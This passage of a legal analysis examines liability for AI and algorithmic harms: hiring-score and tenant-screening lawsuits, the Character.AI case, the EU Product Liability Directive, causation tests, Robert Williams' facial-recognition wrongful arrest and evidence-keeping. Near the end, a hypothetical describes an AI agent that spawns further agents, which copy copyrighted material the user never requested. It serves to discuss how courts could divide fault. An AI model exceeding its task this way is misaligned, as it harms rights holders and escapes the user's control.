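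The FCRA would help the woman most by giving her a chance to see the duplicate wage and have it corrected, ideally before she fell behind on her rent. It would help her less if every entry were right and the model used a bad proxy, because she would have no false fact to dispute. She would also have trouble claiming damages from a state agency, because states generally keep their immunity. The US Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about a federal housing loan, that people can sue federal agencies under the Act.

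### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to apply the Act to a developer. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold, whose software gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for an applicant's likelihood of success. They allege that employers often discard low-scoring candidates before anyone looks at their applications, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). If the scores are consumer reports, Eightfold should have given applicants a way to dispute them, and employers should have sent notices that hardly any send now.

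The case depends on what Eightfold does with the data. Under the FCRA, a reporting agency assembles or evaluates information about people to provide reports to third parties. The applicants allege that Eightfold compiles data scraped from social media and other websites (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Eightfold denies this. In its motion to dismiss, it described itself as a maker of software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

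TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* defends Eightfold by arguing that a firm selling database software does not become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it. It adds that the law concerns whoever operates the reporting function. The comparison works for a program that only stores files, but it is less convincing for one that turns a file into a score, since "evaluates" fairly describes that. Eightfold has a better argument about third parties, because it is hard to say who is reporting to whom when an employer uses a tool it has bought to analyse its own applicants' documents.

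Jacobs, in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, reports that Eightfold's models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. This does not show whether Eightfold adds outside information to a particular applicant's file, because a company can train a model on other people's profiles without doing so. Jacobs also notes that the US consumer finance regulator issued guidance in 2024 treating algorithmic hiring scores as likely consumer reports, and withdrew it under the Trump administration.

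The case is now in federal court, where the judge has had all the arguments on the motion to dismiss since July 2026 but has not yet ruled. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* warns employers that a ruling for the applicants would mean they had a duty all along, including towards people they have already rejected. Employers could not avoid responsibility by blaming Eightfold, because the Act places the user's duties on them directly and no vendor contract removes those duties.

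### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as an agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's recruitment platform. He says he was qualified for them, but he got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor at the same company. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

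Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the statutes the plaintiff relied on apply to employers. But those statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and she saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who reads résumés in an office.

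The judge also explained which vendors would not be liable. If an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet company nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has helped decide whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be. This is the liability gap that Custers and colleagues describe. In this area of law, a judge could close it because Congress had already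 put the word "agent" in the statute.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is not the same as intending it to. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

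In Mobley, the judge decided only that the claim could go forward. Workday was the alleged agent, and the employers were its principals. Hilbert wrongly presents the case as one in which the court held a company liable as the principal of its AI agent.

In May 2025 the judge allowed people aged forty and over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at that stage as a low bar. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, but she found that the applicants had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system.

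A June 2026 ruling made the vendor's responsibility less dependent on that of its customers. Workday had argued that its liability under Californian law must depend on whether its customers were liable, but the judge held that an agent is directly liable for what it does itself on an employer's behalf (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also let people outside California sue under the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

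### What Mobley still has to prove

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the applicants also asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once, for everyone, whether that logic discriminates.

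On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the classes and asked the judge to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday points out that two different companies built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data in the case do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

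According to Workday, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence against the applicants' claim, because most applications for most jobs fail anyway. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers than at the others.

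That requires data the applicants do not have. Someone who receives a rejection email cannot tell whether the employer had switched on a particular feature, and a single applicant can hardly calculate a disparity between age groups. The group has also had difficulty getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to compel production of two categories of evidence it had requested, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). If Judge Lin breaks up the group after the hearing on 9 March 2027, the law will still allow claims against vendors, but few people will be able to afford one.

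### Tenant scores and chatbots

Louis v. SafeRent raised a similar issue in housing. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of the rent. The landlord's management company turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and another tenant alleged that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored the voucher.

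SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge let claims against it proceed under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The parties settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed not to issue scores for voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated them. SafeRent could make that change for applicants across the country, which no single landlord could have done. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

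Discrimination law gave the claimants in Mobley and SafeRent a way to reach a vendor. Garcia v. Character Technologies relied on product liability, and the claim extended beyond the chatbot's developer to an alleged supplier of the underlying technology. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The founders of Character Technologies had worked on language models at Google, which later licensed the company's technology and rehired them.

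In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including two theories against Google. The first was that Google was a component maker, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying model and helped to build it into the product. The second was that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Character Technologies had argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech, but Conway declined to treat them as speech at that early stage. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered how much Google had contributed.

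Online companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. Hilbert describes how the judge in K.G.M. v. Meta distinguished publishing users' content, which the law protects, from designing features such as beauty filters, which it does not. A jury then awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google. The case concerned social media, but the distinction would also help claimants who object to how a company built an AI system.

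### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

An injured European claimant would have an easier route. Under Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985, software is a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and an AI developer is a manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for that product.

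Suppose the system that predicts complications of diabetes was trained on records that include few people like a particular patient. It wrongly rates her as low risk, and she has a heart attack that treatment would have prevented. She does not have to show that the developer was careless. The product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court considers reasonably foreseeable uses and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes, the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

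She can sue several parties. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. A general-purpose language model inside a medical app could be such a component. Its maker has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

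A data supplier's position is less clear. Components include digital services that a product needs to work, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, an example given in the Directive's introductory text. A firm that streams live readings into a medical device could therefore be liable for them. But the same text says that information as such is not a product, so a clinic that supplied a single file of patient records for training has a good argument that it made neither a product nor a component.

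The rules on evidence address the difficulty Mobley faces. If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer does not disclose the evidence it was supposed to.
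- She shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- She shows that it obviously malfunctioned during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and her injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. Finally, if the technology's complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court will presume the rest. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

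The presumption about safety rules will be weaker at first than lawmakers intended. The obvious rules for a claimant to cite are the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but they will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, she would have to find a breach of some other law, such as the rules on medical devices.

Developers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it in some circumstances. The test covers scientific and technical knowledge as a whole, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. It also cannot argue in its defence that a defect appeared only after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing security update, within its control. Its standard terms cannot exclude liability to an injured person.

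Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. If a state is late, the patient cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Her country's courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

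### Harms the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data are used even partly for professional purposes. A successful claimant can recover the resulting financial losses, such as a patient's lost wages.

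The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any injury or damage to property. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves either. So it would not have helped Mobley or Louis, and it does not help the woman whose benefit stopped, because unpaid rent is pure economic loss. Most people harmed by administrative decisions lose money, a job or a home without being physically hurt.

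If the wrongful stop had made her clinically depressed, her illness would count as damage under the Directive. She would still have to persuade a court that the program's score caused her illness and that the program was unsafe, even though scoring benefit claims has little to do with safety. Robodebt's victims might have had the same problem, since much of their suffering was psychological but the defect was a rule about averaging income.

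EU data protection law fits her case better. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial or emotional damage from organisations that break its rules, including the rule that personal data must be accurate. The payroll-data firm could be liable on this basis if it decided how to use the wage data. If it only processed the data for someone else, it could be liable if it broke its own duties as a processor or ignored its instructions. A firm is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. That would be difficult for the payroll-data firm, whose own file contained the duplicate, but much easier for the software company if the agency ran the model itself.

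### Does a human in the loop excuse the developer?

Workday's main defence is that recruiters make the decisions. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies often use human reviewers as a shield in this way. A person may be in the loop to operate the system, or in the hope that she will catch its mistakes. But when the system hurts someone, her presence also lets the developer blame human error, and the court may never examine whether the product was safe. Disclaimers and limits on liability in contracts also protect the developer.

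Tschider mainly argues that supervision cannot make up for a poor design. Reviewers usually do not know what range of decisions the system can make or how it goes wrong, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular output. Some companies now expect ordinary consumers to supervise products they cannot understand. Tschider would shift liability to the people "outside the loop", who select the data and who design, train and test the system.

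The experiments with CORA partly support this, since dermatologists often deferred to wrong answers that a citation appeared to support. Tschider's argument is weaker for mistakes that a reviewer can see, like the duplicate wage in the woman's payslips. Even then, a reviewer's failure does not show that the developer tested its product. Under the Product Liability Directive, if a defect and a doctor's oversight together injure a patient, the developer still owes her full compensation and can try to recover some of it from the doctor or the hospital afterwards. American defendants have more room to argue about human error.

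Developers reply that they cannot foresee or control what each customer does. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and a company with that many customers cannot check every vacancy. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 partly reflects this argument by tying a developer's liability to the uses the developer intended.

The argument about control is stronger than the one about foresight. The legal test of foresight is only whether someone could foresee the kind of harm. Blycha and colleagues therefore conclude that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its deployer can foresee, and does not excuse the deployer. They write mainly about deployers, but a developer that knows its model behaves unpredictably is in a similar position.

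A developer also cannot rely on lack of control as a defence when it is using the system itself. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That kind of failure can happen without a customer's involvement. The court has not yet decided whether the allegation is true.

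For ordinary vendors, a court can ask whether the fault was in something all customers received, such as a bad proxy in the model, or in something one customer chose, such as the score at which someone loses her benefit. Judge Lin let Mobley's claim proceed partly because Mobley had plausibly alleged that a common component discriminated at many employers.

The product sold to every customer lacked a test for duplicate wages, so the software company could not blame the benefits agency's settings for the omission. It might still argue that the agency had promised to send clean data. To answer that, the woman would need to see the contract, the test records and the file that reached the model, all of which belong to someone else.

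## How could a court trace one failure back through the chain?

The wage file, the software company's test records and the agency's contract are useful only to someone who knows what to look for in them. A court does better to start from one decision and work backwards than to ask why "the system" failed, which would soon leave it lost among five parties. Most of the questions it needs are already familiar to lawyers from negligence cases.

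1. Fix the harmful decision. The court names one act, by one body, on one date. In the benefit case this is the stop to the woman's payments. The risk score alone would have cost her nothing if nobody had acted on it.
2. Recover what happened. The court needs the input data, the version and settings of the model, its output, and a record of what the reviewer saw and did.
3. Ask at each link whether proper conduct would have changed the outcome. The court must first decide what proper conduct was. It should compare the official with one who opened the payslips, and not imagine the case with no official at all.
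4. Test foreseeability. This test is easy to pass if the court describes the harm broadly, since everyone knows that AI systems make mistakes. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that such general foresight can establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not help to divide fault between parties who all had it.
5. Record how the failures combined. Some failures do harm only together, while others would each have been enough alone.

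Whether the victim can sue a particular party is a separate question, because immunity may protect someone who plainly contributed to the harm.

### When two safeguards fail

The but-for test in step 3 can give a strange result when two safeguards fail, depending on how they were connected.

In the benefit case, either the software company's test or the official's check would have kept the payments coming, so both failures pass the but-for test. Neither party can excuse itself by pointing to the other's failure.

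Now suppose that the safeguards worked only as a pair. The company should have put a warning about duplicate entries on a separate page, and the official should have read that page before approving a stop. Neither did. The company can argue that a warning would have changed nothing because the official would not have seen it, and she can argue that opening the page would have changed nothing because it was blank. Both are right, so under the but-for test neither of them caused the harm.

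| How the safeguards work | If only the company does its job | If only the official does hers | Result of the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Payments continue | Payments continue | Both failures are causes |
| Both are necessary | Payments stop | Payments stop | Neither failure is a cause |

Judges faced this problem long ago in cases about fires. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. American courts have still generally held a person who carelessly started one of the fires liable, often by asking whether that fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each act as a cause if it would have been enough by itself to cause the harm.

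The UK Supreme Court used a related example in a 2021 insurance case, Financial Conduct Authority v Arch. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet the court thought it appropriate to call each one a cause. A test associated with the legal scholar Richard Wright gives the same answer. It counts a condition as a cause if the condition was a necessary element of a set sufficient for the result. If it takes 14 people to move the bus, each of the twenty belongs to some group of 14 that needed every member.

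Courts are less consistent about precautions that nobody took. American courts often reject a claim over an inadequate warning if the user admits that she ignored the warnings she did receive. In England, the House of Lords accepted in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997) that a defendant cannot avoid liability for one breach of duty by arguing that it would have gone on to commit another. Under that rule, if the benefits agency had been responsible for both the warning and the official, it could not have used one failure to excuse the other.

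When two separate organisations are responsible for the safeguards, it is fairest for the court to ask whether the woman would have kept her benefit if both had done their jobs. If so, the court can treat both failures as causes and compare how serious they were when it divides the fault.

Sometimes only one of two careless parties caused the harm, and nobody can tell which. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and held both liable when neither could. A court might treat two vendors the same way if an agency bought faulty scores from both and nobody could establish which score it had used.

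### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams' lawyers collected evidence about almost every link in the chain that led Detroit police to arrest him. The harmful decision was the arrest on 9 January 2020, when officers handcuffed him in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The officers wrongly believed he had stolen five watches from a Shinola store in October 2018.

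Two documents from his side of the lawsuit give the fullest account. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) is by a face recognition specialist his lawyers hired. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, filed the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) on his behalf. The case settled, so no jury tested either account.

Detroit police sent three stills from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, who searched a database of about 49 million photos, including arrest photos, prison photos, and photos from current and expired driving licences. DataWorks Plus had supplied the search system, which ran matching programs made by two other companies, Rank One Computing and NEC. Each program turns a face into a mathematical description, compares it with the descriptions of the faces in the database, and ranks those faces by similarity.

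Each program returned either 243 candidates or none, and in this search both returned 243. Rank One's program put Williams' expired licence photo in ninth place. Its list omitted his current photo, which was also in the database, and NEC's list included neither photo. A separate search of an FBI system found no candidates. A program that returns a fixed number of faces, however weak the resemblance, will suggest only innocent people if the thief's photo is not in the database.

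In the still, a baseball cap hid part of the thief's face, which was in shadow and at an angle to the camera. King estimates that the centres of the eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart. Leading vendors had told him that they could work with about 35 pixels if nearly everything else about the picture was ideal, and that the risk of a false match rose significantly below that.

A state police analyst chose Williams from the candidates by eye. She rated the still "poor" and noted that she could not properly see features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline. Her supervisor received the comparison at noon on 11 March 2019 and approved it four minutes later. The report sent to Detroit carried a prominent warning that the match was only a lead and did not give police probable cause, the reasonable grounds they need for an arrest.

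Detroit's crime intelligence unit passed on the lead without making its own comparison, and Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. According to the ACLU, a shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to force its staff to appear in court. In July Bussa instead arranged for a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the store's video, to look at six photos. Another detective had allegedly told her about the face recognition match, and she had a still from the video in front of her while Bussa stood nearby. She picked Williams, but her choice added very little evidence because she had in effect repeated the software's comparison.

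Bussa then asked for an arrest warrant. The ACLU alleges that he called the match a "hit" and did not disclose that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the still was of poor quality, or that the matching photo came from an expired licence. None of his supervisors was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping department with no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved it in August.

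### Testing the links

| Link | Possible failure | Would proper conduct have prevented the arrest? | Did Williams sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State photo database | It kept his expired licence photo | Deleting the photo would have, but keeping it may have been proper | No |
| Software companies | The system accepted a very poor still | Probably, if it had filtered out such images | No |
| State police | The analyst and supervisor issued a lead from a still she had rated "poor" | Yes | No |
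| Detroit's intelligence unit | It made no comparison of its own | Probably | Only through the city |
| Detective | He used a line-up without an eyewitness and left facts out of the warrant request | Yes | Yes |
| City and police chief | They had no policy on face recognition at the time of the search and did not train new detectives | Probably | Yes |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | They approved a weak request without seeing the video | Probably, if they had asked for more evidence | No |

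The database shows why the court has to define proper conduct before it applies the but-for test. Williams would not have been a candidate without the expired photo, so keeping it was a cause of his arrest. But the photo was genuine, and if the state had deleted it, another innocent man might have been arrested instead.

Most of the other safeguards could have prevented the arrest on their own. For example, the ACLU alleges that Bussa never checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit.

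However, the state police and Detroit could each deny that their own failure made a difference by pointing to the other's. The state police left the similarity score and the other candidates out of their report, and Detroit had allegedly never trained Bussa to judge a face recognition lead. The state police could argue that an untrained detective would have ignored the score, and Detroit could argue that training would not have helped him without it. If a trained detective with the full results would have dropped the lead, a court should treat both failures as causes.

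Nearly everyone involved could have foreseen the risk of a false match. DataWorks had told Detroit in its bid for a contract that some images might be unsearchable unless someone corrected the angle and lighting. The state police had printed a warning on the lead. King thinks the still's defects should have been obvious to anyone who used the technology regularly. The warnings from DataWorks and the state police also give them a defence, since they can say they told Detroit not to do what it did.

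Williams is Black, and King's research found a higher rate of false matches for Black faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has found that false match rates often differ tenfold or more between demographic groups. These findings support a complaint that Detroit exposed Black residents to a greater risk. They don't prove that the disparity caused this match, because a system set to return 243 faces can produce false candidates even if it works equally well for everyone.

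American courts use a version of the but-for test when a warrant request omits facts. They add the missing facts and ask whether the corrected request would still show probable cause. Bussa's corrected request would probably have failed, since it would have consisted of a weak match and the opinion of someone who had never seen the thief. The magistrate's approval does not automatically protect Bussa. In Malley v. Briggs (1986), the US Supreme Court held that an officer can be liable for requesting a warrant if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the evidence was insufficient.

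### Whom Williams sued and what changed

In April 2021 Williams sued Bussa, the police chief and the city. Under Section 1983, the federal statute used in the MiDAS litigation, a city is liable for its own policies, customs and failures to train, but not automatically for its employees' mistakes. To hold the city liable, his lawyers had to trace the failure past the detective to the department. They alleged that Detroit had no policy on face recognition until April 2019, a month after the search, and had suspended its course for new detectives for at least three years.

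Williams did not sue the state police force, the prosecutor or the magistrate because they are immune from damages. He could have sued the state police analyst personally, but she would have claimed qualified immunity and pointed to the warning on her report. He also did not sue the software companies, which do not have this immunity. They would probably have argued that their programs only suggested candidates and that the police chose the settings.

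In July 2020, before the lawsuit, Detroit's police chief called the detective's work "sloppy, sloppy" and said that the department's newer policy would have prevented the arrest. The department had adopted that policy in September 2019, after the magistrate approved the warrant. It restricted face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, which ruled out a search over stolen watches. But nobody reviewed the warrants that officers had already obtained from older searches, and police arrested Williams on one of them less than four months after the policy was adopted.

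The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The other terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a face match and a line-up alone. They need further independent, reliable evidence.
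- They may not hold a line-up on the basis of a match unless they have an independent reason to suspect the person. The witness must have seen the crime, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
- They must attach the face recognition report to any warrant request. The report must include the original still, any changes to it, its defects and the date of the matching photo.
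- They must audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads since February 2017, and tell prosecutors about any that had no independent support.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, but the agreement binds only Detroit. The state police and the software companies were not parties to it, so it doesn't prevent the state police from sending another city a lead based on an equally poor still image.

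### A similar arrest, a different result

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. She spent 10 hours in jail, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Biometric Update reports that a face search had matched the suspect to an arrest photo of her taken eight years earlier, even though a recent licence photo was available. The carjacking victim then picked her out of a line-up, which Fortune (2023) describes as a positive identification.

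In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy granted summary judgment to the only remaining defendant, the detective who had prepared the warrant request (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. She also found that the detective had not immediately known of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said an appeal was under way, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*.

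The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) summarises a brief in which the organisation supported Woodruff and argued that the face match had tainted the rest of the investigation. Face-matching software finds people who resemble the suspect, so if police put an innocent match in a line-up, even an honest witness may well pick that person. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* blames such line-ups for every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

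The cause of Woodruff's arrest traces back to the search. But Judge Levy had to decide only whether this detective had legal grounds for the arrest, and even a mistaken eyewitness can supply those grounds. A victim can therefore know how a failure happened and still lose her case.

### Who keeps the records?

Detroit could agree to an audit because its intelligence unit had kept a log of face recognition requests since 2017. But even with the documents from the lawsuit, King could not fully reconstruct the search. Without the 2019 version of the algorithm, he could not tell whether the system had found the thief's face unaided or had automatically enhanced the picture. The database had also grown to about 55 million photos by 2023, so repeating the search might have produced a different list.

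Newer systems can change even faster. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, notes that companies alter these systems after release, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later.

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP, argues that EU law is getting better at establishing who has a legal duty. The harder problem is that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but often fail to log the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the thresholds and any later processing of the result.

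In the benefit case, the evidence would probably be in several places:

| Record | Likely holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Wage file as sent | Payroll-data firm | Whether the duplicate was already there |
| Wage file as received | Benefits agency | Whether the duplicate appeared later |
| Model version and test results | Software company | Whether anyone had tested for duplicates |
| Score and threshold | Agency, or the software company if it runs the model | Why the system recommended a stop |
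| Official's screen activity and caseload | Agency | Whether she opened the payslips and had time to read them |
| Approval and legal advice | Minister's department | What the minister knew |

Charles (2026), in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One*, warns that when one automated system acts on the output of others, nobody may have recorded the evidence a claimant needs to connect her injury to a particular defendant.

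The EU's AI Act will help in part once its high-risk rules apply. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The Act sets out detailed log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, which would include a search like the one for the Shinola thief. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The list omits the software version, the similarity threshold and the candidates the analyst rejected.

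Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A claimant may therefore be able to find out how a system was designed long after the logs of the decision about her are gone.

Keeping the search log for six months would have been too short for Williams. The state police approved the lead on 11 March 2019, so the period would have ended that September, about four months before his arrest. He did not know about the search, so he could not have asked anyone to keep the log.

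A longer retention period means storing more personal data about people who may never complain. One compromise would be to keep full records of decisions that went against someone. The benefits agency would keep the files on its 10,000 recommended stops a year and delete most of the others, keeping enough anonymous data to check the model for bias.

### Trade secrets

A software company may refuse to hand over records because they contain trade secrets. In American civil cases this is rarely decisive, because a judge can order disclosure and limit who sees the records, for example to the lawyers and their experts. Criminal courts have varied. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge consulted a COMPAS score, never learned how the program weighed its factors because its maker treated that as a trade secret. But in State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a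 defendant information about the face recognition system that had led police to him, including its error rates.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the issue in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation she could understand, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A similar procedure would let a judge examine the software company's test records without revealing them to its competitors.

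### When the records are missing

Courts can penalise a party for spoliation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan has used a definition that covers destroying, significantly altering or failing to preserve evidence when a lawsuit has begun or is reasonably foreseeable. Williams' lawyers had trouble getting some of their evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* lists a June 2022 order compelling the city to provide evidence and two requests for sanctions a year later, one of them over a witness the city had allegedly failed to prepare.

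American federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to lost electronic records, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan told a claimant in a dispute about a missing recording. The rule applies if a party that should have preserved a record for a lawsuit did not take reasonable steps to do so, and the record cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can take measures to repair that harm. But the judge can presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell the jury that it may presume this, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the record.

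This rule does little about routine deletion. If a vendor had erased Williams' search log after six months, before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, he would have lost the evidence and the court could not have held the loss against the vendor.

English courts can be more generous to claimants when the defendant had a separate duty to create the record. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010), which concerned a ship worker's hearing loss, the employer had failed to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes it hard for the claimant to produce evidence risks adverse findings. On this reasoning, a company that ignored a legal duty to keep logs could not benefit from their absence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive similarly presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.

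A judge should infer from a missing record only what that record could have shown. If the software company cannot say which version of its model scored the woman, a judge could reasonably assume that the version had no test for duplicates, but should not infer anything about whether the official opened the payslips. Before drawing an inference, the judge should let an independent expert search for the record, because in Benavides v. Tesla the claimants' experts recovered crash data that Tesla had not produced.

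### Two methods for more independent systems

Failures by AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, are harder to trace than those of a program that ranks photos. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it, because the system itself cannot have intent or foresight in the legal sense. The goals it pursues would be a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of how the developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide culpability among the people and organisations.

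In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for this and may not know about it. Evidence about the safety design could show whether the developer had set limits on copying and whether someone had removed them.

Building the graph requires design documents, test results and records of how the systems affected each other, most of which the developers and deployers hold. To divide fault, someone must also decide how much weight to give each connection. No log contains those weights, so two experts could agree on every connection and still divide the fault differently.

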